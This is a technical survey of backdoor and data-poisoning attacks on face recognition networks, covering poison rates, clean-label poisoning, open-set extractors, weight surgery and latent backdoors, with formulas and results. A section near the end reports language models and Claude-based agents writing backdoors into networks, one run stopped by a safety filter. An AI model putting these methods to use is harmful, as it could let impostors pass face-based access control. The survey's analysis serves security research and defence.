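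The two networks of Chen and colleagues allow a rough comparison on faces, since DeepID could adapt all its features and VGG-Face only its last layer. The faint sunglasses required 57 poisoned images against DeepID and 1,154 against VGG-Face, which fits the theory. Random noise gave the opposite result, with 11 images enough for VGG-Face. Perhaps the frozen layers already produced unusual features for noisy pictures, so the last layer could easily learn to separate them. The networks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

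Poisoned training images don't always create a backdoor. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) found settings in which a strongly regularised model, meaning one that training keeps simple, was accurate on clean images and resisted the trigger. Such a model is too simple to learn the more complicated decision rule that a backdoor requires. DeepID, which fitted 99.94% of its training images, was more than flexible enough to learn such a rule.

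### Two replications

Liu and colleagues had to rebuild the sunglasses backdoor before they could examine it. They took 100 images of each of the 1,283 people and used 90% for training. They chose 180 people at random, added the sunglasses to their faces and labelled them all as the target. The resulting DeepID network identified 97.8% of clean images correctly and classified every triggered test image as the target.

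This confirms that the attack doesn't depend on one team's code. It says less about how few images are enough. If Liu and colleagues used one picture of each of the 180 people, their poison rate was about 0.16%, some 16 times higher than 57 images in 600,000. The dataset and the network were also the same as in the original. (They went on to remove the backdoor by pruning, which a later section covers.)

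In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) used the same data and network but tried many more triggers. They trained 50 backdoored networks, each with a different hat, bow tie, mask, fake moustache or pair of sunglasses as its trigger, and added 500 poisoned images to each training set. The attacks succeeded on 99.19% of triggered images on average and 87.24% in the worst case. On clean images, the backdoored networks averaged 98.34% accuracy, slightly above the 97.86% of their clean network.

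Chen and colleagues tested their backdoors with other glasses and found that the wrong pair never worked. Raj and colleagues' results cast doubt on this finding. They searched a collection of accessories similar but not identical to the attackers', adjusting size and position. For 92% of the networks, the best match they found fooled the network on more than 80% of faces. A different pair of red sunglasses can evidently set off a backdoor made for red sunglasses, so an innocent visitor might set one off by accident.

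### Poison with correct labels

In clean-label poisoning every label is correct, so a reviewer can't find the poisoned images by looking for wrong labels, but the network learns the trigger less readily. If a picture really shows Maria, the network soon gives her a high probability, so $1-p_y$ in the formula above is close to zero and the sunglasses add almost nothing to the weights for Maria.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, worked around this by making a picture that looks like one thing to a person and another to the network. They start with a base picture $b$, say of a dog, and a target picture $t$ of a fish that they want the network to misclassify. The poisoned picture is

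$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x)-f(t)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert x-b\rVert^2$$

where $f$ gives the features just before the last layer and $\lambda$ balances the two goals. The second term keeps $p$ looking like the dog, so a reviewer labels it "dog", correctly. The first moves its features next to those of the fish. When training shifts the boundary between the classes to put $p$ on the dog side, the fish goes with it.

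Unlike a backdoor triggered by sunglasses, this attack changes the result for one chosen picture without adding a trigger to it, and the attacker must know the network that computes $f$.

When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer, one poisoned picture was enough for the attack to succeed in all 1,099 trials, and accuracy on other pictures fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. They point out that the task favoured the attack, because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training pictures to fit. When they retrained every layer, a single poisoned picture failed because the early layers changed to separate it from the target again. The attack then needed about 50 poisoned pictures, each with the target faintly blended in, and succeeded about 60% of the time on one pair of CIFAR-10 categories.

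Shafahi and colleagues mention that face recognition could be attacked but ran no tests on faces. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) tests backdoor attacks on photographs of ten volunteers who wore real accessories. The network started from weights trained on a large face dataset. The goal was to make it identify one chosen volunteer as another, the target, when the first wore sunglasses. Poisoning was limited to 5% or 10% of the target's images.

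Adding correctly labelled pictures of the target in sunglasses had no effect for four of the five pairs of people. It worked for the fifth, probably because that target already wore similar glasses. A method close to that of Shafahi and colleagues succeeded 87% of the time for that pair and at most 30% for the others. A newer method, which makes the poisoned images push the network's weights in the direction the attacker wants, reached 98% to 100% for all five pairs when it altered 10% of the images by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. When the limit was 8 levels, success ranged from 0% to 98%. Clean-label poisoning can therefore work on faces, but its success depends heavily on who is imitating whom, and telling ten people apart is much easier than telling 1,283 apart.

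### A fixed list of names

In all these face experiments, the network had a fixed list of names that included the target. It had also trained on other pictures of most of the people who wore the digital triggers.

Most deployed systems do not name people from a fixed list. Maria enrolled only after the makers of her door's extractor had trained it and deleted its output layer, so Tom could not have labelled a picture "Maria" in that training set. If he had chosen a celebrity from the training set as the target, the weights that tied the sunglasses to that name would have been deleted with the output layer. The earlier layers might still give everyone in those sunglasses a similar embedding, but an experiment that only tests which name a network outputs cannot show whether two strangers wearing them would match.

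## Poisoned images in networks that compare unfamiliar faces

Suppose Tom adds pictures of people with a small coloured patch on their faces to the training set of the extractor that Maria's door uses, and labels them all with the same actor's name. The makers delete the output layer after training, so the pictures can help him only if they change the remaining layers in a way that affects people who weren't in the training set.

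### What the false label teaches

A margin loss pulls each image's embedding towards the centre of the labelled person. Tom's poisoned pictures show Ahmed, Julia and hundreds of others with the patch, labelled as the actor, while their ordinary pictures are still in the training set under their own names. The network therefore has to place each person near their own centre without the patch and near the actor's centre with it. The layers that the engineers keep learn to do this by letting the patch override the face. Le Roux and colleagues describe the result as a region of the embedding space that the backdoor reserves for triggered faces.

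A short calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Take two strangers who wear the patch in front of the finished extractor, and suppose that each lands 30° from the actor's old centre $c$, the angle that Deng and colleagues saw at the end of ordinary training. Their embeddings are

$$e_1 = \cos 30^\circ\, c + \sin 30^\circ\, u_1, \qquad e_2 = \cos 30^\circ\, c + \sin 30^\circ\, u_2$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are directions at right angles to $c$ that carry whatever remains of the two faces. Their cosine similarity is

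$$e_1\cdot e_2 = 0.75 + 0.25\,(u_1\cdot u_2).$$

In a space of 512 dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so the last term is close to zero and the similarity is about 0.75. Without the patch, two strangers typically score close to 0. The actor's centre served only to give patched faces a common point to move towards during training, so deleting it afterwards has no effect, and any other name would have worked as well.

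The region doesn't help Tom if Maria enrolled normally. Her stored embedding was computed from her own face, and the embedding of Tom's face with the trigger lies somewhere else. Either somebody has to enrol with an embedding inside the region, or Tom needs a different kind of backdoor.

### Who has to enrol and who has to wear the trigger

Le Roux and colleagues distinguish three backdoors on extractors.

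| Attack | Who enrols | Who can get in | Whom the attacker must know before training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-to-One | A chosen victim, without a trigger | One chosen attacker | Both of them |
| All-to-One | An accomplice wearing the trigger | Anyone wearing the trigger | No one |
| Master Face | Anyone, without a trigger | Anyone wearing the trigger | No one |

In a One-to-One attack, the network gives Tom's face an embedding close to that of Maria's. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik et al., 2024) proposes a way to detect this type of backdoor. Tom would have to decide to impersonate Maria before anyone trains the network, so the attack is poorly suited to a published extractor that thousands of firms download.

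For an All-to-One attack, Tom needs an accomplice. Julia, who works in the building, enrols with the patch on her face, and Tom later wears the same patch and gets in as Julia. He gains only Julia's access, and she could have let him in herself. But the backdoor lets any number of people come and go without her, and the log records their entries as Julia's.

FIBA, the mask attack on clean extractors, requires the same two steps but no tampering with the training. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024), which introduced FIBA, reports tests on six face recognition networks, five commercial face authentication services and three internet-connected devices. An All-to-One backdoor is therefore worth tampering with the training for only if its trigger is less conspicuous than a patterned mask.

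A Master Face backdoor would be the most dangerous of the three, because Tom could wear the trigger and match Maria, or anyone else enrolled in the system, without an accomplice.

### Backdoors that ruined ordinary recognition

Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, tested whether the closed-set method also works when networks compare unfamiliar faces. They trained backdoored classifiers on 5 to 100 people, then used the networks to compare faces from the LFW and WebFace collections. The networks were FaceNet, ArcFace, MagFace and QMagFace; the last two are related to ArcFace and take image quality into account. The triggers were a mask, a hat, a red square, and real and digitally added sunglasses.

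The table shows false non-match rates for ArcFace with the hat on LFW. A lower rate is better for the operator in the ordinary columns and for the attacker in the last one.

| People in training | Ordinary pairs, 1 false match in 10,000 | Ordinary pairs, 1 in 1,000 | Triggered pairs, 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 99.3% | 97.9% | 72.8% |
| 25 | 83.8% | 66.7% | 10.2% |
| 50 | 61.9% | 44.5% | 17.4% |
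| 100 | 57.4% | 41.0% | 26.4% |

Even when trained on 100 people, the network missed 57.4% of same-person pairs at a setting that allowed one false match per 10,000 comparisons of different people. Deng and colleagues' untampered ArcFace extractor missed 5.8% at that setting on IJB-B, a harder test than LFW. An operator would notice if a door system rejected staff more than half the time, and Voth and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone would use such a network.

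The trigger itself worked better than the word "fail" in the paper's abstract suggests, at least with ArcFace. With 25 people in training, the network linked the hat to the target in about 90% of comparisons at a threshold that allows one false match in 1,000. But results varied widely between networks. For the red square on WebFace, with 100 people in training, a triggered pair that should match scored higher than a pair that should not 99.8% of the time with ArcFace and 56.2% of the time with MagFace. Guessing would give 50%.

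Dane (2023) had already found in a bachelor's thesis, *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, that the closed-set attacks did not transfer to open-set systems, and had proposed a remedy that Voth and colleagues call Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss. It replaces the usual training objective with a sum of two parts. One rewards the normal behaviour that the conventional attack destroyed on faces without the trigger, and the other rewards the malicious behaviour on faces with it. Dane reports that the resulting attack on open-set systems is highly effective.

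Only an attacker who runs the training, such as a dishonest contractor or the supplier of a finished network, can use this loss. After this work, it seemed possible that poisoned data alone could not put a usable backdoor into an open-set extractor.

### Poisoned data alone, with 85,000 people

Le Roux and colleagues found that it can. They trained five clean extractors on MS1MV2 for 120 epochs, then on poisoned data for another 70 at a tenth of the initial learning rate. The trigger was either a 15-by-15-pixel patch of random colours in the bottom right corner of the face or a faint wave pattern across the whole face. They then compared pairs of photographs from seven test sets, with each pair showing two different people, both with the trigger.

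The false-label attack added the trigger to images of random people, making up 5% of the training set, and labeled them all as the same person. With either trigger, all five extractors matched essentially every triggered pair in every test set. Poisoning with correct labels was much less effective.

| Extractor | Margin loss | Patch, false name | Patch, correct name | Wave, correct name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
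| GhostFaceNetV2 | SphereFace | 100% | 0.5–7.3% | 9.4–33.9% |
| MobileFaceNet | CosFace | 100% | 0.1–3.5% | 24.9–61.9% |
| ResNet50 | CosFace | 100% | 0.1–2.5% | 6.0–22.8% |
| RobFaceNet | ArcFace | 100% | 0.3–6.0% | 44.1–83.8% |

The ranges cover the seven test sets. SphereFace is an older margin loss that multiplies the angle instead of adding to it. The fifth extractor, IRSE50, also reached 100% with false names, but its training broke down when Le Roux and colleagues combined the patch with correct names.

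The patch fails with correct names, probably because no picture then trains the network to let the patch override somebody else's face. Le Roux and colleagues report a poison rate of 30% for these attacks. This must mean 30% of the target's own images, about 20 pictures for an average person, because no one accounts for 30% of MS1MV2.

The poison probably contributed little to the wave's partial success with correct names. Le Roux and colleagues don't report how often a clean extractor on its own matches two people who both show the trigger, but their tests of whole systems, which a later section covers, give a good idea. In those tests, an untampered MobileFaceNet matched 89.6% of pairs of different people who both carried the wave, but only 2.9% of pairs who both carried a small patch. A pattern over the whole face evidently makes people look alike to the network even when it hasn't been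 trained on poisoned images. The patch results are therefore the best evidence that poisoned data creates a backdoor, since the match rate rose from a few per cent to 100%.

On ordinary faces, most of the backdoored extractors performed about as well as the clean ones. At a false match rate of one in 10,000 on IJB-B, the clean ResNet50 missed 10.6% of same-person pairs and the version with the patch backdoor missed 11.0%. MobileFaceNet's miss rate rose more, from 15.3% to 20.1%. A version of MobileFaceNet in which the backdoor did not work missed 19.8%, so the extra training may have caused the increase rather than the backdoor.

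### Whether the training regime explains the disagreement

Le Roux and colleagues trained their network on about 850 times as many people as Voth and colleagues did in their largest experiment, and this difference alone could account for the damage to ordinary recognition. A network can tell five people apart by a few features, perhaps a beard and the shape of a hairline, so training doesn't require it to keep the finer distinctions that separate one stranger from another. Likewise, Sun and colleagues found in 2014 that training on more celebrities made the features their network learned better for comparing strangers.

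The trend in Voth and colleagues' results supports this explanation. In the hat experiment, the error on ordinary pairs at one false match in 1,000 fell from 97.9% with 5 people to 41.0% with 100. On WebFace it fell from 96.5% to 52.3%, and it was still falling between 75 and 100 people. The results stop at 100 people, so they don't show what happens at 85,000.

The number of people doesn't explain everything. In the same experiment, the error on triggered pairs was lowest with 25 people and then rose, so adding people did not always make the backdoor better. The two teams also used different measures of success. Voth and colleagues measured how well the network linked the trigger to a target identity. Le Roux and colleagues measured only whether the network matched two people who both had the trigger. This may be easier to achieve, because the network can place the triggered faces anywhere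 as long as they are close together.

Most likely, Voth and colleagues showed that backdoors trained on few people are weak, and controlling the loss is one way to overcome this. Training on a very large dataset is another, and most developers of extractors do that anyway. Neither team ran a direct test, which would repeat one team's attack while increasing the number of people from 100 to 85,000 and changing nothing else.

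### Random names and Master Faces

In their attempts at a Master Face backdoor, Le Roux and colleagues put the trigger on random people's pictures and shuffled the names among them, hoping that triggered faces would end up close to many people at once. The highest attack success rate was 15.2%, for GhostFaceNetV2 with the wave trigger on a test that compares frontal faces with profiles. Some of these matches were probably ordinary mistakes, because the network's accuracy on ordinary pairs in that test was only 92.6%. On LFW, the same network matched 0.9% of pairs. With the patch trigger, ResNet50 and MobileFaceNet matched 0.0% on all seven tests.

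When both people wore the trigger, however, the same networks matched 95.5% to 100% of pairs. Shuffled names had produced an All-to-One backdoor by accident. The loss suggests why. If names are random, nothing in a triggered face helps to predict its label, so the embedding that minimises the average loss

$$e^{*} = \arg\min_e \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{y=1}^{K} \ell(e, y)$$

is the same for every triggered face, where $K$ is the number of people in the training set and $\ell(e,y)$ is the margin loss for embedding $e$ and label $y$. The network does best to ignore the face and send everyone with the patch to a single place, roughly equally far from everybody. The reserved region therefore doesn't even need an actor's name. It needs only labels that the faces cannot predict.

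This matters to an attacker who buys expired domains. The VGG Face pictures on the domains that Carlini and colleagues found for sale are spread across many names, so swapping them would be close to labelling them at random. But Le Roux and colleagues tested random names only at a poison rate of 5%, about 30 times the rate those domains would give. The effect was also fragile. Inside a complete system, the MobileFaceNet trained with shuffled names matched only 2.4% of pairs with the patch, compared with 97.8% when all the false labels gave the same name.

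Geometry makes a true Master Face difficult. Suppose the embeddings of $n$ enrolled people are at right angles to one another, as those of strangers roughly are. The squares of one embedding's cosines with all of them cannot add up to more than 1. If it is to exceed a threshold $\tau$ with each of them, then

$$n\,\tau^2 \le 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \le \frac{1}{\tau^2}.$$

At a threshold of 0.3, a single face can match at most 11 such people, whether the gallery holds 50 or 50,000.

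Control of the loss did not get around this. In the one experiment where Le Roux and colleagues gave the attacker that power, they kept all labels correct and added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{face}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j}\big\lVert e_i^{\text{clean}} - e_j^{\text{triggered}}\big\rVert$$

Here $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of clean and triggered embeddings, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. The term pulls every triggered embedding towards every clean one. The attack's success rate was at most 9.4%. The point with the smallest average distance to all the clean embeddings is somewhere in the middle of them, and it may not be close to any of them.

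Master Face backdoors worked in earlier research on Siamese networks, which process two pictures side by side and learn to judge whether they show the same person. Such a network may be able to learn directly that the trigger means "same".

Real embeddings are unevenly spread, and attackers can exploit the crowded areas without a backdoor. In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) targeted systems built on commercial face recognition services. By paying at most $100 to use the same service, an attacker can learn enough about its embedding space to construct faces that match as many people as possible. Earlier studies had found that such faces did no better than random strangers against modern networks. Paik and colleagues raised the impersonation rate to as much as 9.5 times that of random strangers, with 5 to 30 attempts allowed. At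 a false match rate of one in 100,000, thirty attempts by random strangers succeed about 0.03% of the time, so the attack would succeed about 0.3% of the time at best.

### How many poisoned images an extractor needs

Five per cent of MS1MV2 is 290,000 images, far more than Tom could slip in unnoticed. Le Roux and colleagues therefore lowered the poison rate step by step, using MobileFaceNet, the patch and a single false name. The table gives each rate as a number of images out of the dataset's 5.8 million. Training used random batches of 1,024 images and adjusted the weights after each one. At poison rate $\beta$, a batch contains $1{,}024\,\beta$ poisoned images on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is $1-(1-\beta)^{1024}$.

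| Poison rate | Poisoned images | Average per batch | Batches with at least one | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 290,000 | 51 | practically all | 100% |
| 0.01 | 58,000 | 10 | practically all | 100% |
| 0.005 | 29,000 | 5 | 99% | 99.9–100% |
| 0.001 | 5,800 | 1.0 | 64% | 96.1–99.3% |
| 0.0005 | 2,900 | 0.5 | 40% | 99.5–100% |
| 0.0001 | 580 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.4–4.2% |

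The backdoor worked almost perfectly with 2,900 poisoned images and not at all with 580. The threshold lies between these numbers, but Le Roux and colleagues did not test any values in that range. Success was slightly lower at a poisoning rate of 0.001 than at 0.0005, which suggests that results vary by a few points between training runs.

In the closed-set experiments of Chen and colleagues, about 50 images in 600,000 were enough, a rate of 0.00008. The lowest successful rate for the extractor is six times as high, and because the dataset is also much larger, the attack takes 58 times as many images. Fifty images in MS1MV2 would be a rate of less than 0.00001. The weak insider from the earlier sections, who can add a few dozen pictures, would probably fail to plant a backdoor in an extractor trained on a dataset of this size, at least with this patch.

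Adding 2,900 pictures under the actor's name also makes the attack easier to detect. The average person in MS1MV2 has 68 images, so the actor would have more than 40 times as many, about 98% of them poisoned. A developer who counted the images under each name would notice this immediately. An attacker who runs the training as a contractor is less likely to be caught this way, because the customer may never see the data.

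### Whether the network forgets the trigger between batches

Le Roux and colleagues attribute the sudden failure to forgetting. They suggest that when few batches contain a poisoned image, the network forgets what it learned from one before it trains on the next, and so never learns the backdoor. According to them, the failure occurs when batches contain less than one poisoned image on average.

The paper's figures don't quite fit that description. The average number of poisoned images per batch falls below one at a poisoning rate of about 0.001, yet the backdoor still worked at 0.0005, when 60% of batches contained no poisoned images. If forgetting is the cause, the network can retain what it learned about the patch over the two or three batches that typically separate poisoned ones at 0.0005, but not over the ten or so at 0.0001.

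Rarity alone doesn't prevent learning. Someone with 68 images in MS1MV2 appears only about once every 83 batches, yet the network learns to recognise that person. A patch may still be easier to forget than a face, because the whole dataset trains the network to detect eyes and noses, while only poisoned pictures maintain the kernels that detect the patch.

The total exposure doesn't show whether there were enough poisoned images either. Over 70 epochs, the network processed the 580 poisoned images about 40,000 times in total, roughly ten times the exposure that was enough for DeepID to learn the sunglasses used by Chen and colleagues. But those sunglasses covered much more of the face than the patch, which takes up less than 2% of the picture, and DeepID was trained from scratch. MobileFaceNet started from weights that already recognised faces well and did not respond to the patch, and its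 training steps were small and shrank further. A few hundred pictures may have had too little effect to change it. When Le Roux and colleagues trained extractors from scratch to test a defence, triggered faces typically began to match sooner than ordinary ones.

Le Roux and colleagues tested only one batch size, but changing it would distinguish between these explanations. With a poison rate of 0.0001 and batches of 5,120, there would again be an average of one poisoned image for every two batches. If gaps between batches cause the failure, the backdoor should then work with only 580 images, and developers who train with very large batches are more exposed than the table suggests. If the backdoor still fails, the number of poisoned images or the size of the steps is the more likely reason.

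## Tampered models: edited weights, pretrained networks and federated training

Poisoning the training data of a large extractor requires getting thousands of pictures past its developers, but an attacker who can change the extractor itself may need only a few photographs of the people involved. That attacker could be the supplier who publishes the network, an employee of the firm that installs Maria's door, or an intruder on the computer that runs the network.

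### Searching for weights that admit one impostor

Dumford and Scheirer searched by trial and error for weights that would make a network accept one person's unaltered face as somebody else's. Their program picked a small random set of weights in one layer, added random amounts to them and tested the result. After repeated attempts, it kept the version that most often accepted the impostor as the target, provided accuracy on everyone else had fallen by no more than 1.5 percentage points. Then it tried another random set.

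Dumford and Scheirer used a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, trained on the VGGFace2 collection of celebrity photographs. They enrolled 500 people by averaging the embeddings of 100 photographs of each person. They altered only the first layer, changing 1% of its weights at a time. In a standard ResNet-50, that is about 94 of the network's more than 20 million weights.

Dumford and Scheirer tried 150 pairs of impostor and target, with 300 to 400 altered networks for each pair. For 38% of the pairs, they found a network that accepted the impostor more than 15% of the time. For 15% of the pairs, the rate was at least 40%, which they count as a success, and a few networks reached 75%. Testing a couple of hundred altered networks took 12 to 18 hours.

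A 40% chance of success is enough at a door that allows several attempts. But the untampered system was only 88.7% accurate, so its threshold must have accepted many more false matches than a door set to allow one in 10,000. At a stricter threshold, the impostor's embedding would have to move much closer to the target's. Dumford and Scheirer are confident that more tuning would produce a backdoor for any pair of people, but their search found nothing plausible for 62% of the pairs, so this remains unproven.

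### Hiding one person or merging two

In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) replaced the search with a short calculation that changes only the extractor's last weight matrix. They call this weight surgery. A particular person's face activates the backdoor, so nobody has to wear or display a trigger. One version hides a person, so the network no longer matches two photographs of her. The other merges two people, so the network accepts either as the other.

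The embeddings can be pictured as points on a globe. The matcher compares two points by the angle between them, measured from the centre of the globe. All of Maria's photographs land in one small region, and each other person's photographs land in a region of their own. We can turn the globe so that Maria's region surrounds the North Pole, then flatten the globe onto the plane of the equator by moving every point straight up or down.

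Julia's photographs were close to the equator, so they hardly move. Maria's end up near the centre of the disc, on all sides of it. Two of her photographs, just east and just west of the pole, were a few degrees apart and are now 180° apart when measured from the centre of the disc.

On a real globe, this would also affect people at middle latitudes. An extractor with 512 dimensions has far more room, and strangers' embeddings are nearly at right angles to Maria's, so almost everyone else is close to the equator. If $v$ is the average direction of Maria's embeddings, scaled to length 1, flattening replaces each embedding $e$ with

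$$e' = e - (e\cdot v)\,v.$$

As the calculation for the patch in the previous section showed, two embeddings that each lie 30° from a common centre have a similarity of about 0.75, which comes entirely from the shared centre. Flattening removes the shared part. Because the matcher ignores length, only the similarity between whatever is particular to each photograph remains, and it is close to zero. Julia's embeddings have a typical height of only $1/\sqrt{512}\approx 0.044$ above or below the equator. If two of her photographs had a similarity of 0.75 and share that height, they now have

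$$\frac{0.75-0.044^2}{1-0.044^2}\approx 0.7495.$$

Merging works by flattening in a different direction. On a sheet of paper, an arrow pointing east can represent the centre of Tom's photographs, and an arrow of the same length pointing north from the same starting point can represent the centre of Maria's. The line between the two tips runs from north-west to south-east. Flattening along that line moves both tips to its midpoint, so both arrows end up pointing north-east.

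The arrows have also shrunk to 71% of their length. The differences between individual photographs are mostly perpendicular to the page and have not shrunk, so the merged group is wider than either person's group was. Zehavi and colleagues compensate by stretching the space in the north-east direction by a factor of about 1.41. The table gives the similarities for an idealised case in which every photograph lies 30° from its person's centre and strangers are exactly at right angles.

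| Pair of photographs | Untampered | Maria hidden | Tom and Maria merged | Merged and stretched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two of Maria | 0.75 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| One of Tom, one of Maria | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Two of Julia | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Flattening and stretching are linear operations, meaning that each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. The last layer of an extractor is usually linear too, so the attacker can multiply the two matrices and replace the layer's original matrix with the product, which is the same size. The attacker needs some photographs of the people to be hidden or merged, but no pictures of anyone else and no training run.

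Merging Tom with Maria is a One-to-One attack, but Tom can choose his victim after training, and neither has to be in the training data. The merged network also accepts Maria as Tom, which could reveal the attack if Tom is enrolled in the same system.

### How well weight surgery works

Zehavi and colleagues tested the attack on an open-source version of FaceNet with 512-number embeddings. They hid ten celebrities, one at a time, and repeated each attack 100 times. The network failed to match two photographs of the same celebrity in 97.02% of comparisons for Logan Lerman, the lowest figure, and 98.31% for Margot Robbie, the highest. Accuracy on LFW started at 99.35% and fell by at most 0.10 percentage points.

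To test merging, they chose four pairs of celebrities who look very different. The network classified Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson as the same person in 98.47% of comparisons, and the rate was at least 98.14% for the other three pairs. They estimated that Dumford and Scheirer's random search had an average success rate of about 37%. Accuracy on LFW fell by 0.02 to 0.12 points.

The results for people chosen at random are less uniform.

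| Training data | Benchmark | Hiding succeeds | Merging succeeds | Accuracy before | After hiding | After merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGGFace2 | LFW | 97.41% | 94.82% | 99.35% | 99.32% | 99.30% |
| CASIA-WebFace | LFW | 97.67% | 89.73% | 98.30% | 98.33% | 98.33% |
| VGGFace2 | SLLFW | 99.48% | 77.48% | 94.85% | 94.69% | 94.66% |
| CASIA-WebFace | SLLFW | 99.53% | 67.52% | 92.75% | 92.68% | 92.74% |

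SLLFW is a version of LFW in which the pairs of different people look alike, so its best threshold is stricter than LFW's. A stricter threshold makes merging harder and hiding easier, because the photographs need less scattering before they stop matching. Doors and border gates generally use stricter thresholds than the one that gives the highest accuracy on LFW. The 98.47% figure therefore probably overstates Tom's chances at such a door, but the figures for hiding should still apply.

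Merging could let someone travel on another person's passport. Hiding could help a person on a watchlist walk past a camera unrecognised, or stop the police from linking sightings of the same person on different streets. Hiding wouldn't help anyone get through Maria's door, because a hidden person no longer matches their own enrolment.

One network can contain several of these backdoors, even if the attackers don't know about each other. When Zehavi and colleagues put backdoors for all ten celebrities in the same network, each attack still succeeded at least 96.39% of the time, and accuracy on LFW was 98.87%.

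### Passing off the edit as fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a public extractor by freezing its early layers and retraining the last one on their own pictures. Weight surgery also changes only the last layer, without adding layers or changing the size of the matrix. An attacker could therefore download a well-known extractor, edit it and upload it as a version fine-tuned for a purpose such as better resistance to adversarial examples.

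A customer who compared the upload with the original would find identical early layers and a different last layer, as with honest fine-tuning. If the customer tested the upload on LFW, its accuracy would be within about a tenth of a percentage point of the original's. The last layer's weight matrix can hold traces of the flattening, which a later section covers.

Customers who adapt the network further might undo the backdoor. The edit sits in the layer that they are most likely to retrain, and the earlier layers still carry the information that distinguishes Tom from Maria. Zehavi and colleagues tested the edited networks without any further training, so how often retraining would remove the backdoor is unknown.

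### Asking a language model to edit the weights

Designing a change like this used to require somebody who understood the network's geometry. Two studies from November 2026 show that general-purpose language models can now do this from written instructions. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave five language models the weights of a network and a description of the backdoor to add. The models received no images from the task and could not run or train the network. All five put a working backdoor into a small network that reads handwritten digits, and GPT-6 Astra changed only six numbers to do it. Only GPT-6 Astra succeeded with all three networks in the study, including one that classifies CIFAR-10 images, and its backdoors worked on 100% of triggered inputs.

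In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) used agents built on two Claude models to attack larger networks that interpret pictures and text together. The agents could run the network on a small set of images but could not train it. For networks that screen out harmful pictures, the agents designed a trigger that changed no pixel by more than 4 of 255 levels, and 93% to 100% of triggered pictures produced the result the attacker wanted. A safety filter stopped one of the six runs on the screening networks. Each attack cost less than $30.

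Neither study tested face recognition. A competent programmer could already perform weight surgery, so language models make less difference there. They matter more for backdoors with a trigger, which previously required either training or considerable skill. An attacker with access to the weights now seems able to create such a backdoor without a face dataset or much knowledge of neural networks.

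### Backdoors that survive retraining

A supplier who expects customers to replace the last layers can put the backdoor deeper in the network. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, called this a latent backdoor. Suppose the supplier publishes a network that identifies celebrities, and Maria's employer plans to retrain the last two layers to identify its staff. Maria isn't a celebrity, so the published network has no output for her, and an attacker can't attach a trigger to her name.

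The attacker can attach it to her features instead. Using photographs of Maria, the attacker finds the numbers that her face typically produces at an inner layer $K$, then trains the network with the loss

$$J = \ell\big(y, F(x)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(F_K(x_{\text{trigger}}),\, \varphi\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for naming the person $y$ in picture $x$. In the second, $F_K$ is the output of layer $K$, $\varphi$ is Maria's typical output there, $D$ measures the difference between them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. Training brings the layer $K$ output for any face with the trigger close to Maria's. The attacker puts the celebrity output layer back before publishing the model, so Maria's name no longer appears in it.

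The employer completes the backdoor without knowing it. The frozen layers produce nearly the same numbers for Maria and for Tom with the trigger. When the employer trains the last layers to output "Maria" for her numbers, those layers also learn to output "Maria" for Tom with the trigger. The employer's own training pictures are all clean, so searching them for a trigger would find nothing.

Yao and colleagues tested this on face identification with the 16-layer VGG-Face network. The trigger was a digital square that covered 4% of the picture, with a pattern computed for the target. They planted the backdoor at layer 14, then retrained the last two layers to name 65 public figures who were not in the original training data. In another test, they built a network to name 13 politicians from video frames, and the attacker used ordinary headshots found through a web search.

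| New network | Attacker's photographs of the target | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 public figures | 45 | 100% | 91.8% |
| 65 public figures | 1 | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| 13 politicians | 10 | 99.8% | 97.1% |
| 13 politicians | 1 | 90.0% | 96.7% |

A single photograph was usually enough, and most people have at least one online. The attacker can also prepare for several possible victims. In the test with politicians, the success rate stayed close to 100% with up to three targets in the same network and fell to 60% with nine.

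The backdoor reduced clean accuracy more than Yao and colleagues suggest when they call it comparable. The version for 65 public figures reached 97.4% with an untampered network and 91.8% with the backdoored one, so the error rate roughly tripled, from 2.6% to 8.2%. A customer who tried only the backdoored network would have had no reason to think 91.8% was low, though one who tried several public networks might have picked a better one.

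The backdoor works only if the customer leaves layer 14 and all earlier layers unchanged. When Yao and colleagues retrained any earlier layer as well, the attack success rate dropped to 0%. But retraining more layers on the same small dataset also lowered accuracy on ordinary faces, and customers choose pretrained networks because they have few pictures of their own. In 2019, tutorials from Google and Facebook recommended retraining only the last layer.

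Yao and colleagues tested the method only on closed-set systems. It may be even better suited to open-set systems, which usually don't retrain anything when somebody enrols. If a face with the trigger produces Maria's features at an inner layer, its embedding should also be close to hers, and anyone with the trigger could match her normal enrolment without an accomplice.

### Pretrained networks without names

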